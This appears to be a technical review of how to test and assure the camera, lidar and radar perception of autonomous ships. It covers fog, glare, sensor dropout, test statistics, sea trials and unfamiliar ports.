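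A second simulation shows that the closest distance can be misleading. In *A Robust Simulation Framework for Verification and Validation of Autonomous Maritime Navigation*, Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) calculated how much rain and fog weaken radar echoes and converted that loss into position and velocity errors. Their autonomous container ship met one crossing and one head-on ship in a model of the Port of Los Angeles, with every ship travelling at 10 metres per second.

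In severe weather, the position error rose from 0.1 metres to about 60 metres, and the velocity error rose to about 15 metres per second, more than the ships' own speed. Yet the closest distance to the head-on ship increased from 701 to 1,137 metres. The false speeds set off the avoidance program while the other ships were still outside the collision zone, and it switched on and off several times within ten seconds. The largest change of heading rose from 31.5 to 55 degrees. Such a turn wastes fuel in open water, and in a fairway it can put the ship aground or in another ship's path. A more powerful radar reduced the closest distance to 771 metres.

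The errors are again Gaussian, and "severe weather" means 100 millimetres of rain per hour together with fog and waves. At X-band frequencies, rain that heavy weakens radar signals on the order of a hundred times more than the fog does, so the result is mainly about rain. The two simulations suggest judging the planner by the share of runs in which the ship breaches the minimum distance, the number of needless manoeuvres and the room the ship uses.

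### From the ship to the learned model

The requirements so far apply to any perception system, but a team training a neural network needs requirements it can measure on labelled images. Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), a method from the University of York, covers this step. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its six stages. The first two turn system requirements into model requirements, and the others deal with data, training, verification and deployment.

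Their example is a car that must obey stop signs. From the car's speed and braking distance, they derive three requirements on the object detector:

- It detects a stop sign in 95% of images in which one is within 80 metres.
- It reports a sign that doesn't exist in fewer than 1% of images.
- It places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

These requirements don't depend on the technology. The second stage translates them into a requirement that the neural network reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines how many real objects the model finds, how many of its reports are correct and how well its rectangles overlap the true ones. The model must also keep this score across set levels of rain, fog, glare, darkness, obstruction and damage to the sign.

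The translation is the weak point, and Paterson and colleagues want developers to justify it by using distances in the images to show that a model which meets the score also meets the original three requirements. For a ship, developers would often be unable to show this. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 boats, of which 50 are distant kayaks in fog, and the model finds every boat except those kayaks. It has found 95% of the boats and can still score above 0.90.

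The 95% and 1% figures also need care at sea, because the effect of errors depends on whether they occur together. A camera that takes two images per second records 150 during a 75-second approach. Missing the kayak in 5% of them means missing it in seven or eight images. If those images are consecutive, they cover almost four seconds, and a tracker that deletes objects after one second would lose the kayak. A false report in 1% of images means an average of one every 50 seconds, or 72 an hour. The tracker would remove most of these if they occurred at random, but false reports caused by lens flare can persist for as long as the sun is in the picture.

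For the cargo ship's camera, better model requirements would set a separate minimum for each type of craft, range of distances and band of visibility, and would limit consecutive misses. The visibility bands should be in metres, because two test teams could easily interpret the AMLAS example's fog grades (none, low, medium or high) differently. Separate minimums also multiply the work, since the example's six features already make 1,728 combinations.

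Under AMLAS, experts can review the translation, or the team can simulate a system whose model exactly meets its requirements and see whether the system is safe. DNV's closed-loop simulator does something very close to the second check. A team could run it with a detector that finds 95% of kayaks, with the misses in runs of eight, and count the collisions.

### Estimating the risk with a Bayesian network

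Both contracts and AMLAS require someone to decide how small the miss rate has to be. A Bayesian network can help. It is a diagram of uncertain events in which arrows show which events influence others, and each event has a table of its probabilities given the events that influence it.

Kupjetz (2026), of the Fraunhofer Institute for Structural Durability and System Reliability, uses a probabilistic network to link a ship's perception failures to their consequences. The probabilities come from the detector's confusion matrix, a table showing how often the detector labels each type of object correctly and what it reports instead when it is wrong. Visibility, sea state and sensor impairments change these probabilities. The network sorts the outcomes into four severity categories from MIL-STD-882E, the US military standard for system safety. In a case study, Kupjetz trained a vision model on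 a public maritime dataset and used its error rates to fill in the network's probability tables.

In a small network with invented numbers, fog occurs in 3% of hours, and the detector misses 30% of kayaks in fog and 2% in clear weather. If kayaks are equally common in both conditions, fog accounts for about a third of all misses. But if a miss leads to a collision in 20% of cases in fog and only 1% in clear weather, where the kayaker can see the ship and get away, fog accounts for about 90% of the collisions. A team that looked only at the detector's accuracy would probably focus on clear-weather images, since they contain most of the misses.

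The result depends on the numbers in the tables. *A multi-method approach to navigational risk assessment for maritime autonomous surface ships* fills its network with expert judgements, weighted by each expert's reliability. Measured error rates are better evidence when the test images resemble the port, but experts may be the only source for conditions that no dataset contains, such as dense fog at night. A confusion matrix counts errors image by image, so it doesn't show whether misses occur in consecutive images.

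Jungbauer, of the naval electronics company TKMS ATLAS ELEKTRONIK, objects that MIL-STD-882E was made for deterministic software and doesn't yet suit machine learning. That is a serious problem for certifying a neural network under the standard's software rules. It matters less for Kupjetz's network, which mainly borrows the severity scale. That scale rates the harm, so a kayaker's drowning is catastrophic whatever kind of software missed the kayak.

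Kupjetz leaves combinations of several sensors and data from sea trials for future work. This is a large omission for fog, where the risk depends on whether radar detects what the camera and lidar both miss. The network could represent the shared failure of camera and lidar with arrows from visibility to both sensors. Contracts are better at showing who has to fix what, because a high risk in the network doesn't show whether the radar maker, the software company or the port has to act.

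The two can be combined by using the network to calculate the number and a contract to assign it. Suppose the cargo ship enters port 200 times a year, six of them in fog, and a small craft is in its path on one foggy approach in 20, or 0.3 times a year. If the owner and the flag state accept one collision in 1,000 years from this cause, and every missed craft leads to a collision, the perception system may miss at most one craft in 300. Showing that at 95% confidence takes about 900 independent encounters in fog without a miss, which would take the ship itself 3,000 years.

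## Testing detection in fog, glare and with worn sensors

The cargo ship would need 3,000 years of ordinary service to meet 900 small craft in fog, so nobody can measure its miss rate that way. Most of the evidence has to come from staged approaches, recordings, altered images and simulators. Published results rely heavily on altered images and simulators, which cost the least but provide the weakest evidence about a real ship.

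### Counting encounters

A system that misses some craft can still get through a test without a miss. If it misses a share p of them, and each encounter is independent of the others, the chance of no miss in n encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual convention, a test rules out any p for which that chance is below 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

For a miss rate below 1%, this gives the 300 or so encounters without a miss mentioned earlier. A plan that tolerates some misses needs more:

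| Misses allowed | Encounters needed to support a miss rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300 |
| 1 | 475 |
| 2 | 630 |
| 3 | 775 |

The team has to choose a row before it starts testing. If it plans 300 encounters, has one miss and then continues to 475, it has given the system two chances to pass. Even a system with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 300 encounters without a miss.

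The miss rate should be calculated from the number of encounters, not the number of images, because successive images show the same object in the same light and fog, so their results are not independent. Suppose a kayak approaches the ship 12 times, the camera takes 300 pictures each time, and the detector finds the kayak in all 3,600. Counting each picture as an encounter would put the miss rate below 0.1%, but 12 encounters without a miss are compatible with a true miss rate of up to 22%.

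Encounters on the same day also resemble one another. Statisticians allow for this with an effective sample size:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of encounters per day and ρ is the correlation between them, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If a team stages 300 approaches on five foggy days, 60 a day, a correlation of only 0.05 makes them equivalent to about 76 independent approaches. The miss rate that the test can support then rises from 1% to about 4%. The team can't estimate ρ from a test without misses, so it has to assume a value and defend it. Spreading the approaches over 30 foggy days is safer, if the weather allows.

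The detector must also stay the same throughout testing. If the developer retrains it after a miss, the earlier successes came from a different version. A team can replay recordings through the new version overnight, but after many rounds the developer has in effect tuned the detector to those recordings, so some of them should be held back until the end.

All footage from a recording session has to go into either the training set or the test set, because splitting it between them can inflate the test score. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, October 2026), a non-maritime study of drone detection, reports a detector that scored 0.698 on clips from the same videos as its training images and 0.567 on entirely separate videos. Some of the gap may be because the separate videos were harder, but reporting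 only the first score would have overstated the detector's performance on new footage.

### What each kind of test can prove

| Test data | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded sea fog | How this camera and detector performed in fog that really occurred | Fog that did not occur; objects that nobody could see |
| Computed fog added to clear images | Which of two detectors copes better with lost contrast | The miss rate at sea |
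| Images from generative models | Weaknesses worth investigating | Performance at any stated visibility |
| Simulator | How the whole chain responds, over thousands of variations | Whether real sensors behave like the simulated ones |
| Sea trial | How the complete system performs on real water | Rare events, and anything that needs hundreds of encounters |

Recorded fog is the most convincing material for testing a detector, but it is hard to label. In *MULTIAQUA*, a dataset from Slovenian waters (Muhovič and Perš, 2025), glare could hide even large objects from the annotators, who had to consult neighbouring images or lidar points. Fog creates the same problem. If annotators can't see a kayak, they don't label it, and the test doesn't count it as missed when the detector fails to find it. The remedy is to put a satellite positioning receiver on the kayak, so that its position is known even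 when nobody can see it.

Few such recordings are public. The November 2026 survey by Liu and colleagues finds that most maritime datasets come from clear weather and consist mainly of colour images. The gaps it identifies are large collections recorded in dense fog with several sensors running together, labels for the visibility and the state of each sensor, and measures of how far away objects can still be observed. REMIDE contains about 1,000 real hazy images of the sea and Overwater-Haze contains 500, but Feng and colleagues note that neither dataset records the visibility in metres. A developer therefore can't use them to test a visibility limit of 500 metres.

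**Computed fog** applies the hazy-image formula to a clear picture. The picture's existing labels still apply, and researchers can show the same scene in any density of fog. However, the formula requires the distance to every point in the picture, which researchers often estimate crudely. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (Pouladi, Ahsani and colleagues, 2026), another drone study, used software that estimates relative depth from a single image. Its fog coefficients run from 0.4 to 3.6, while those of Levy Birkental and colleagues run from 0.05 to 0.14, and neither range can be converted into a visibility. A driving dataset with measured depth uses 0.005 to 0.02 per metre, equivalent to visibilities of 600 to 150 metres at the 5% threshold.

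Computed fog images also have too little noise, because the formula multiplies everything in the clear picture, including the camera's noise, by the transmission t. At t = 0.05, the contrast and the noise both shrink twentyfold. Real fog reduces the contrast but not the noise, because the camera adds noise after the light has passed through the fog. Detectors and dehazing software therefore have an easier task in computed fog than at sea, unless the developer adds noise afterwards.

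**Generative models** learn from examples what fog looks like and can add it to images. Liu and colleagues report that models trained on unpaired clear and foggy images give imprecise control over fog density and may distort object outlines. Models that work from a text description can change the scene so much that the original labels no longer fit. These images can add variety to the training data, but testing requires known boat positions and fog density.

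Simulators can test the tracker and the collision avoidance system as well as the detector. Vasanthan, van de Merwe and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenges of Building Trust in Autonomous Navigation Systems*, describe a framework developed at DNV that uses the results of each run to create new scenarios where the system performs poorly. This finds weaknesses quickly, but the share of failures doesn't measure the miss rate because the search targets hard cases. Estimating that rate requires a separate set of scenarios drawn in proportion to what the ship will meet. Vasanthan and colleagues also want experienced testers to check individual runs, since the automatic scoring can be wrong.

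A sensible plan uses the cheap methods to predict the results of the expensive ones. Suppose the detector finds a grey kayak at 150 metres in images with computed fog of a given density. The team then stages 20 approaches in real fog of that density. If the detector first finds the kayak at about 150 metres, the team has some reason to trust the computed images for other kinds of craft. If it first finds the kayak at 90 metres, the team has to correct the method before relying on its other results.

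### Why average precision is not enough

Most published results give a single score, mean average precision (mAP). Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its reports that are correct. Both vary with the confidence threshold. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall across all thresholds, and mAP is the mean of this area over all object types. In the common version, mAP50, a report is correct if the overlap between its rectangle and the true one is at least half of the total area the two cover.

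Average precision is calculated across all confidence thresholds, but a ship uses only one. Suppose fog cuts the detector's confidence in every real boat from 0.8 to 0.3, and in every false object from 0.3 to 0.1. The boats still rank above the false objects, so average precision is the same as in clear weather. But a ship with its threshold set at 0.5 goes from detecting every boat to detecting none.

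The score also mixes easy and hard cases, as in the earlier example of 50 missed kayaks among 1,000 boats. The invented results below are for the cargo ship, whose draft requirements are to detect larger vessels at 820 metres and kayaks at 245:

| Craft and visibility | Encounters | Missed at the required distance | Miss rate supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vessels over 10 m, 500–700 m | 320 | 0 | Below 0.9% |
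| Kayaks, 1,000–1,500 m | 110 | 2 | Below 6% |
| Kayaks, 500–700 m | 60 | 9 | Below 25% |

The system missed 2.2% of craft overall (11 of 490), but it missed 15% of the kayaks in fog. An assessment of whether it meets a safety requirement for kayaks in fog needs to be based on the 15% miss rate.

The other useful measure is the time to first stable detection, which runs from the moment a craft comes within the required distance until the tracker confirms a track that it then keeps. The cargo ship's budget allows 15 seconds for this. A mean is misleading here too, because a craft that the system never detects has no detection time. Suppose one detector finds eight of ten kayaks after 5 seconds each and never finds the other two, giving a mean of 5 seconds. A second detector finds the same eight just as fast and the other two after 25 seconds, so its mean is 9 seconds even though it is safer.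 Reporting the share of all encounters with a stable track within 15 seconds avoids this problem, as does counting an undetected craft as an infinite delay.

### Detection in simulated sea fog

Feng and colleagues give the clearest maritime figures on how detection changes with visibility. They rendered 12,312 images of ship traffic with Unity, a game engine, and repeated the same scenes at 11 levels of visibility, keeping the vessels, their positions and the camera views fixed so that only the fog could change the result. The detector was YOLO11, a widely used model, trained on real images from Singapore.

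The table gives its mAP50 at six of those levels, on the untreated images and after three of the six dehazing methods they tried:

| Visibility (2% threshold) | Untreated | AOD-Net | DehazeFormer | IPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 0.078 | 0.154 | 0.099 | 0.314 |
| 500 m | 0.156 | 0.275 | 0.218 | 0.451 |
| 800 m | 0.424 | 0.444 | 0.436 | 0.588 |
| 1,000 m | 0.466 | 0.475 | 0.466 | 0.622 |
| 2,000 m | 0.587 | 0.605 | 0.625 | 0.681 |
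| 4,000 m | 0.695 | 0.700 | 0.720 | 0.703 |

Without dehazing, the score falls by less than a third as visibility drops from 4,000 to 1,000 metres, then by almost two thirds from 800 to 500. The cargo ship's visibility of 500 metres at the 5% threshold is about 650 metres on this scale. That is in the middle of the steepest part, where a small error in measured visibility makes a large difference to detection. Tests at only 1,000 and 300 metres would not show where the steep drop begins.

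The images are simulated, and even at 4,000 metres the score is only 0.695. Some of the shortfall probably comes from the difference between the Singapore photographs and the rendered ships, so the way the score changes along the curve is more informative than the scores themselves.

### Removing the haze

In the table, the benefit of dehazing depends heavily on the method. At 800 metres, AOD-Net and DehazeFormer add 0.02 or less, while IPC adds 0.16.

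Feng and colleagues convert these scores into visibility distances. After IPC, the detector does as well in 800 metres of visibility as it would on untreated images in 2,009 metres, but that doesn't justify relaxing traffic restrictions, as they suggest. In 800 metres of visibility at the 2% threshold, an object 2,000 metres away keeps about 0.006% of its contrast. That is far less than one grey level in an ordinary image, so no software can recover a ship from it. The average score can still rise because the detector finds more of the nearer ships, but a ship that has to stop in time needs to detect the distant ones too.

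IPC also rebuilds the image from a learned dictionary of image parts, so it might add a boat that isn't there or replace a real one with open water. A simple check for added boats would be to run IPC on foggy images of empty sea and count the boats the detector then reports.

A better-looking picture is weak evidence of better detection. After Feng and colleagues dehazed an image with 1,300 metres of visibility, it scored almost the same on a standard measure of haze as an image with 3,000 metres, but the distant ship was still unclear. Peak signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the dehazed image with the clear original pixel by pixel, was highest in moderate haze, not in the clearest scenes, partly because dehazing shifts the colours.

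The drone study by Pouladi and colleagues shows when dehazing does help. They trained detectors on clear images, foggy versions of those images, or a mix of the two, and compared results with and without DehazeFormer. The table gives the tracking accuracy of two sizes of detector on one video in the densest fog. Tracking accuracy is 1 minus the ratio of errors (misses, false reports and mix-ups between objects) to true objects.

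| Training images | Small detector: foggy | Small detector: dehazed | Larger detector: foggy | Larger detector: dehazed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All clear | 0.000 | 0.277 | 0.000 | 0.639 |
| Half foggy | 0.566 | 0.663 | 0.578 | 0.108 |
| All foggy | 0.578 | 0.494 | 0.771 | 0.759 |

Dehazing substantially improved detection by the detectors that had not been trained on fog. For those that had, it improved detection in one case and worsened it in three, one of them severely. These results come from one video, so the individual numbers are weak evidence, but the study's detection results on still images follow the same pattern. DehazeFormer had also been trained on fog generated by the same method as the test fog. Feng and colleagues instead used the version its developers released, which may be why it helped so little in detecting their ships.

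A developer who wants to include dehazing should test it with the detector the ship will use, in clear weather as well as in fog. Levy Birkental and colleagues cite work by Kumar and Chadha in which dehazing added artefacts to clear images and caused false detections.

### Training on fog, and what it costs in clear weather

Pouladi and colleagues found that training the detector on foggy images was more reliable than dehazing. Levy Birkental and colleagues didn't test dehazing, but they measured what fog training gains and what it costs. They compared one detector trained on clear images with another trained on an equal mix of clear and foggy ones, at ten densities of computed fog. The score is a stricter average precision that also rewards accurate rectangles:

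| Condition | Trained on clear images | Trained on the mix |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.567 | 0.515 |
| Lightest fog | 0.373 | 0.496 |
| Fifth level | 0.088 | 0.408 |
| Thickest fog | 0.022 | 0.093 |

The gain is largest in moderate fog, at 0.320. Both detectors fail in the thickest fog, and in clear weather the detector that does better in moderate fog scores 9.1% lower than the other.

The names of the fog levels are misleading. The study's formula makes the fog thickest at the centre of the picture, where most of the drones are, instead of using real distances. In a picture 1,920 pixels wide, the "lightest" fog leaves only 11% of the contrast at the centre, and the thickest leaves 0.2%, less than one grey level. Detection collapses in the thickest fog, as physics predicts, and no training could prevent it there. The finding that most of the loss comes in "light to moderate" fog is specific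 to this scale and shouldn't be applied to visibility at sea.

The way the detectors fail is more likely to carry over. At the third level, the clear-trained detector's recall dropped from 92% to 38%, while the rectangles it still produced were about as accurate as before. Pouladi and colleagues also found that fog mainly causes misses and few false alarms. On a ship, this failure gives the operator no warning, since the screen just shows fewer boats.

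The drop of 9.1% in clear weather came with larger relative increases in both missed drones and false reports. The detector trained on the mix missed 10.4% of drones in clear images, over a quarter more than the 8.1% missed by the other detector. The share of its reports that were false was 5.4%, nearly double the other's 2.9%.

Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often fog occurs and how dangerous a miss is. Suppose the same rates applied to kayaks in a port with fog in 3% of hours, and as many kayaks were out per hour in fog as in clear weather. Fog training would then have to prevent at least 74 misses per 100 foggy encounters to offset the 2.3 extra misses per 100 clear encounters. But if a miss in fog is 20 times as likely to end in a collision as one in clear weather, as in the earlier Bayesian example, preventing about four per 100 foggy encounters is enough.

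A ship could avoid the trade-off by carrying both detectors. Liu and colleagues describe a system called Weather-OD that trains a detector for each kind of weather and selects one according to the conditions. The selection would also need testing. For example, a system that relied on a visibility sensor would select the wrong detector if the ship were in clear air with a fog bank ahead.

### Glare and reflections

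The main public benchmarks for glare test segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel as water, sky or obstacle, rather than detection of known objects. Researchers turned to segmentation because, as Muhovič and Perš explain, earlier maritime detectors recognised only the classes they had learned and coped poorly with glitter and reflections. Segmentation also suits the drifting container in the hazard log, since a detector may have no class for it.

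The MODS benchmark, from 2021, has 24,090 frames from a stereo camera and scores both segmentation and obstacle detection. LaRS, from 2023, has 4,006 images from lakes, rivers and seas, including reflections and bad weather, and describes the scenes with 19 attributes. According to Muhovič and Perš, general-purpose networks did significantly better on LaRS than networks designed for the sea, which is useful for choosing a network. For a safety argument, a developer would use the attributes to pick out the difficult scenes and, in each, count reflections reported as obstacles separately from real obstacles missed in glitter on the water.

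MULTIAQUA also includes a data split that reserves images with strong sun glare and reflections for testing. Muhovič and Perš expect thermal and polarisation cameras to help in these conditions (a polarisation camera can distinguish reflected light), but their experiments on MULTIAQUA compare day with night.

Glare is easy to stage. The draft design domain excludes conditions where the sun is near the camera's axis and up to 15 degrees high, so the important tests are those with the sun between 15 and 20 degrees. Near the equinox at 45 degrees north, the sun takes about half an hour to cross that band, once in the morning and once in the afternoon. If a small boat can make ten approaches in each half hour, 300 approaches take 15 sunny days. By using the same boat and alternating approaches towards the sun with approaches away from it, testers can tell how many of the misses are due to glare.

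### When a sensor drops out

Developers usually compensate for a weak camera by combining it with other sensors. MULTIAQUA tests how such a system performs when the colour camera becomes almost useless. Muhovič and Perš recorded with colour, thermal and near-infrared cameras, lidar, radar and other instruments, and published 3,293 synchronised frames from six outings. They trained networks on colour, thermal and lidar data recorded only in daytime, then tested them on 200 frames from one night on the river Ljubljanica.

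The networks depended too much on the colour image. At night, a standard network scored 11.9% on movable obstacles such as boats and swimmers when it used colour alone, but 10.9% when thermal and lidar were added. The score is the overlap between predicted and true obstacle pixels as a percentage of their combined area. The colour image had always been good enough during training, so the network could do well without learning much from the other sensors.

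Muhovič and Perš changed the training. The network processed every example twice, once with all the data and once with the colour image set to zero. They also gave the colour branch and the branch for the other sensors separate outputs during training, so that each had to produce a usable answer by itself. The night score rose to 37.3. They then removed sensors from the test data:

| Data available at night | Standard training | Changed training |
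|---|---|---|
| Colour, thermal and lidar | 10.9 | 37.3 |
| Thermal and lidar | 0.0 | 38.1 |
| Colour and lidar | 9.0 | 21.4 |
| Colour and thermal | 7.7 | 17.4 |
| Lidar only | 0.0 | 21.9 |
| Thermal only | 0.0 | 17.5 |
| Colour only | 7.8 | 4.6 |

After the change, the network did slightly better without the dark colour image than with it, so a bad sensor can be worse than a missing one. In daylight, the changed network scored slightly lower than colour alone, at 93.6 compared with 94.3 averaged over all classes.

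These are relative results. A network can detect a boat even if it outlines it poorly, so a score of 37 doesn't mean that it finds 37% of boats. The annotators labelled the night frames on the thermal images, which may favour the thermal camera. Muhovič and Perš also chose the best training stage for each network using the same images as for the reported scores, which makes those scores somewhat optimistic. The 200 night frames all come from one night, so they amount to few independent encounters.

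The researchers expect the method to extend to fog, rain and snow if some of the sensors stay largely unaffected. This is the case at night, when darkness disables the colour camera but does not affect lidar or the thermal camera. Fog weakens both the colour camera and lidar, so the relevant result is the one for the thermal camera only, which scored less than half as much as the full set of sensors. Dense fog weakens the thermal camera too. None of the six outings had rain or snow, and the published fog result comes from a simulated driving dataset, where adding the separate outputs alone raised the average score from 47.2 to 57.8.

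Testers can check whether two sensors fail differently by running both on the same encounters. Suppose the camera misses 30 of 100 kayaks in fog and the lidar misses 40. If their failures were unrelated, the two sensors would both miss about 12 of the same kayaks. If they both miss 28, the lidar has detected only 2 of the 30 kayaks the camera missed, and the team can't treat it as an independent layer in the safety argument. The camera and radar would probably share fewer misses, since fog hardly affects radar, although radar has its own difficulty with kayaks.

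Detection also depends on how the software combines the sensors. If it accepts any object that a single sensor detects, it misses fewer objects but raises more false alarms. Requiring detections from two sensors reduces false alarms but misses more objects. In fog, for example, a kayak that only the radar detects would never reach the tracker. In 2017, Prasad and colleagues proposed, but did not test, a design that weights the sensors by weather and distance. In haze, the visible-light camera would dominate for the first few metres, infrared out to a few kilometres, and radar beyond that.

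### Dirty lenses and misaligned cameras

Blanking out a camera, as in MULTIAQUA, simulates a failed camera but not one with salt on its lens, which still produces an image that the detector uses, with less contrast and more stray light. The draft design domain includes lenses that preserve at least 80% of the contrast of a clean lens, so the team should test at 80%, the lowest contrast at which the system must still work.

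The most efficient test uses two identical cameras side by side. The crew cleans one every day and lets salt spray build up on the other. Both cameras see each passing craft in the same weather and light, so the effect of the salt shows up in the craft that only one of them detects. Suppose the clean camera detects 12 craft that the salty one misses, and the salty one detects 2 that the clean one misses. If salt made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 1.3% of the time. Fourteen disagreements can therefore show that salt affects detection, whereas measuring a 1% miss rate takes hundreds of encounters.

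Misalignment is easier to test because a program can imitate it closely enough by shifting recorded images. In a camera with a 60-degree field of view and images 1,920 pixels wide, turning the bracket by half a degree shifts the image 16 pixels sideways. A four-metre kayak seen from the side at 245 metres is about 30 pixels long, so its radar echo, when plotted on the shifted image, still falls on or near it. Seen end-on, the same kayak is only four or five pixels wide, and the echo falls on empty water beside it. The software may then discard the echo or report one kayak as two objects.

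Liu and colleagues list loss of calibration among the unsolved problems of combining sensors, since pitching and long-term vibration gradually degrade it. A test should therefore repeat the same recordings with shifts of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 degrees to find the shift at which matches between camera and radar begin to fail. If that happens at 0.08 degrees, the draft limit of 0.1 degrees is too high. A few tests should also combine salt, misalignment and fog, because a confidence score that stays above the threshold under each condition alone may fall below it when they occur together.

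### Trials on ships

The most detailed recent figures from a commercial ship come from a trial by the classification society Lloyd's Register and Orca AI, which sells camera systems for ships' bridges. Workboat365's *LR and Orca AI advance validation of AI-enabled navigation systems* describes a five-day, 828-nautical-mile voyage on a small container ship from Gioia Tauro in Italy to Malta via Montenegro. The system had day and thermal cameras on top of the bridge, and a Lloyd's Register assessor was on board.

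The trial recorded vessels 98 times, every half hour in open water and every five minutes in heavy traffic. These observations covered 739 targets, including small or unlit vessels that the radar had failed to identify. The reported precision is 94% and the reported recall is 98.6%, with 635 correct detections "out of the 739 targets".

These numbers are inconsistent. If there were 739 real targets, 635 correct detections give a recall of 86%, which means the system missed about one target in 7. If the recall was 98.6%, there were only about 644 real targets, and the system missed 9 of them, or about one in 70. Adding the roughly 41 false reports implied by a precision of 94% brings the total to 685, which leaves 54 of the 739 unexplained.

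The reference list is also weak because it was compiled partly from the Orca AI system's own screen and recordings, as well as from radar, AIS and visual observation. A boat that only the cameras detected could therefore count in the system's favour, and any boat that every source missed was left off the list. The trial recorded targets every five minutes, so the same vessel can appear several times, and the 739 targets represent fewer than 739 independent encounters.

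The trial's aims included operations in reduced visibility, but Workboat365 reports neither the visibility nor the number of observations made in fog. The trial is reasonable evidence that the system detects most traffic on an ordinary Mediterranean voyage, but it provides no measure of the system's performance in fog.

SAFEMATE, a Norwegian project that DNV and its partners launched in 2022, had a longer trial on one route. According to DNV's *SAFEMATE showing the way for autonomous shipping*, Kongsberg Maritime built the prototype, which combines cameras, radar and AIS and advises the crew on how to avoid other vessels. It ran on the ferry Bastø VI between Moss and Horten, on a busy part of the Oslofjord. DNV developed the methods for checking it and tested it in simulators at NTNU, which cost less than repeated sea trials. DNV's *Autonomy for maritime safety* adds that the system was meant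 to warn navigators of uncharted obstacles.

The ferry produced hundreds of gigabytes of data a day, which the team compared with what the navigator did. This comparison tests the system's advice well but detection poorly, because a navigator who holds course past a distant kayak leaves the same record as one who never noticed it. The project did confirm that software combining data from several sensors can interpret one vessel as two. The article on the project doesn't report detection rates or hours of fog. DNV's *simaros safe autonomous shipping* describes an earlier project on the same ferry and lists reduced visibility among the conditions that project's system was meant for, which makes the fog results the most interesting ones to publish.

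A ferry on a fixed route could measure detection range in real fog at low cost, because it passes the same buoys on every crossing and the chart gives their positions. If the system logged the visibility and the distance at which it first detected each buoy, a few winters of crossings would show how detection range varies with visibility, without anyone labelling an image. Kayaks would still need staged approaches, preferably with a remotely controlled dummy, because the test is meant to find when the ship fails to detect the kayak, which could endanger a real paddler.

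## Preparing the system for a port it has not seen

The draft design domain for the cargo ship names one charted fairway. If the owner wants to send the ship to a second port, the fairway there may meet every other limit in the draft, from visibility to wave height, and still look unlike anything in the detector's training images.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review from the University of York, distinguishes the design domain from the part of it that a model has learned. The learned part is smaller because the training data have gaps and because training can fail even where data exist. For a traffic-sign detector designed for European cars, a Chinese sign lies outside the design domain, while a rare European sign lies inside it but may not be recognised if only a few training images show it. A new port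 is usually more like the rare European sign, so checking conditions against a list of weather and traffic limits will not show that the model may fail there.

### What changes from port to port

| Feature | How it causes missed detections | How it causes false detections |
|---|---|---|
| Quays and piers | A dark hull blends into a dark wall | Tyres, ladders and fenders resemble small boats |
| Cranes | Their legs hide parts of a boat | Their reflections look like posts in the water |
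| Moored craft | A boat leaving its berth merges with its neighbours | Dozens of moored boats fill the tracker |
| Local boat types | Unfamiliar hulls score below the confidence threshold | Fishing floats resemble kayaks |
| Buoyage | Small or worn buoys go undetected | Racing marks look like channel buoys |
| Background lights | Sidelights disappear among street lamps | Traffic lights look like a ship's sidelights |
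| Reflections | A rowing boat disappears in the mirror image of a building | The mirror image looks like a solid obstacle |
| Water colour | A brown hull has little contrast on silty water | The edge of a muddy river plume looks like an obstacle |

Most of these effects follow from how detectors work, and researchers have rarely measured them separately. Nearly all of them are what Hodge and colleagues call covariate shift, in which the pictures change but their correct labels do not. For example, a boat should still be labelled a boat when the water is brown, so training on more pictures of brown water should help.

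A ship entering a European port keeps red buoys on its port side, while one entering a port in the Americas keeps them to starboard. A detector can find and label a red buoy correctly in both places, but the software can't learn which side to pass from pictures of buoys and has to take that from the chart.

### Unfamiliar surroundings and unfamiliar objects

In a new port, a detector may see a familiar object in unfamiliar surroundings, such as a tug in front of a container terminal, or an object that may belong to no class it knows, such as a drifting pontoon. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), a study of unknown objects in general images, reports that a detector can either ignore an unknown object or report it as something it does know. Reporting the pontoon as a boat is mostly harmless because the ship will avoid it anyway, but ignoring it is dangerous. The paper also notes that developers usually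 choose the confidence threshold that gives the best score on known classes, so the threshold does not account for objects like the pontoon.

*Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025) separates odd examples of a known class, such as an unusual vehicle, from objects of no known class. Which of these problems an unfamiliar vessel presents depends partly on the detector's labels. A detector with the classes "cargo ship", "tug" and "yacht" has no class that fits a sampan. A detector with the single class "vessel" can treat the sampan as an odd vessel, and training on varied vessels prepares it for that. However, the collision avoidance system then no longer receives information on whether a vessel is a tug, which may have a barge in tow.

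Detectors still have no explicit way of handling unknown objects, as *Beyond Known Objects* (2026) points out for road vehicles. Testing how a detector responds to such objects in a port requires images with labels for everything on the water. If the annotators labelled only boats, a correct report of a floating tree would count as a false alarm.

### How much detection drops in other waters

Few published studies train a detector in some waters and test it in others. The two most useful maritime studies mix locations and do not hold out a single port.

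For *WUTDet*, Liang, Bao and colleagues (2026) filmed ships for three months from a supply vessel around Zhoushan in China and labelled 381,378 of them in 100,576 images. Their best detector scored 71.8 out of 100, by the stricter form of average precision, on Zhoushan images kept back for testing. It scored 46.3, more than a third lower, on a mixed set of 3,276 images from Zhoushan and two other datasets.

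The loss in entirely new waters could be larger, because the mixed set still contains Zhoushan images. But the score of 71.8 may be too high, because similar frames could appear in both the training and test sets. The team took frames one to five seconds apart and describes balancing the two sets by scene and ship size, but does not mention keeping all frames from a video in the same set.

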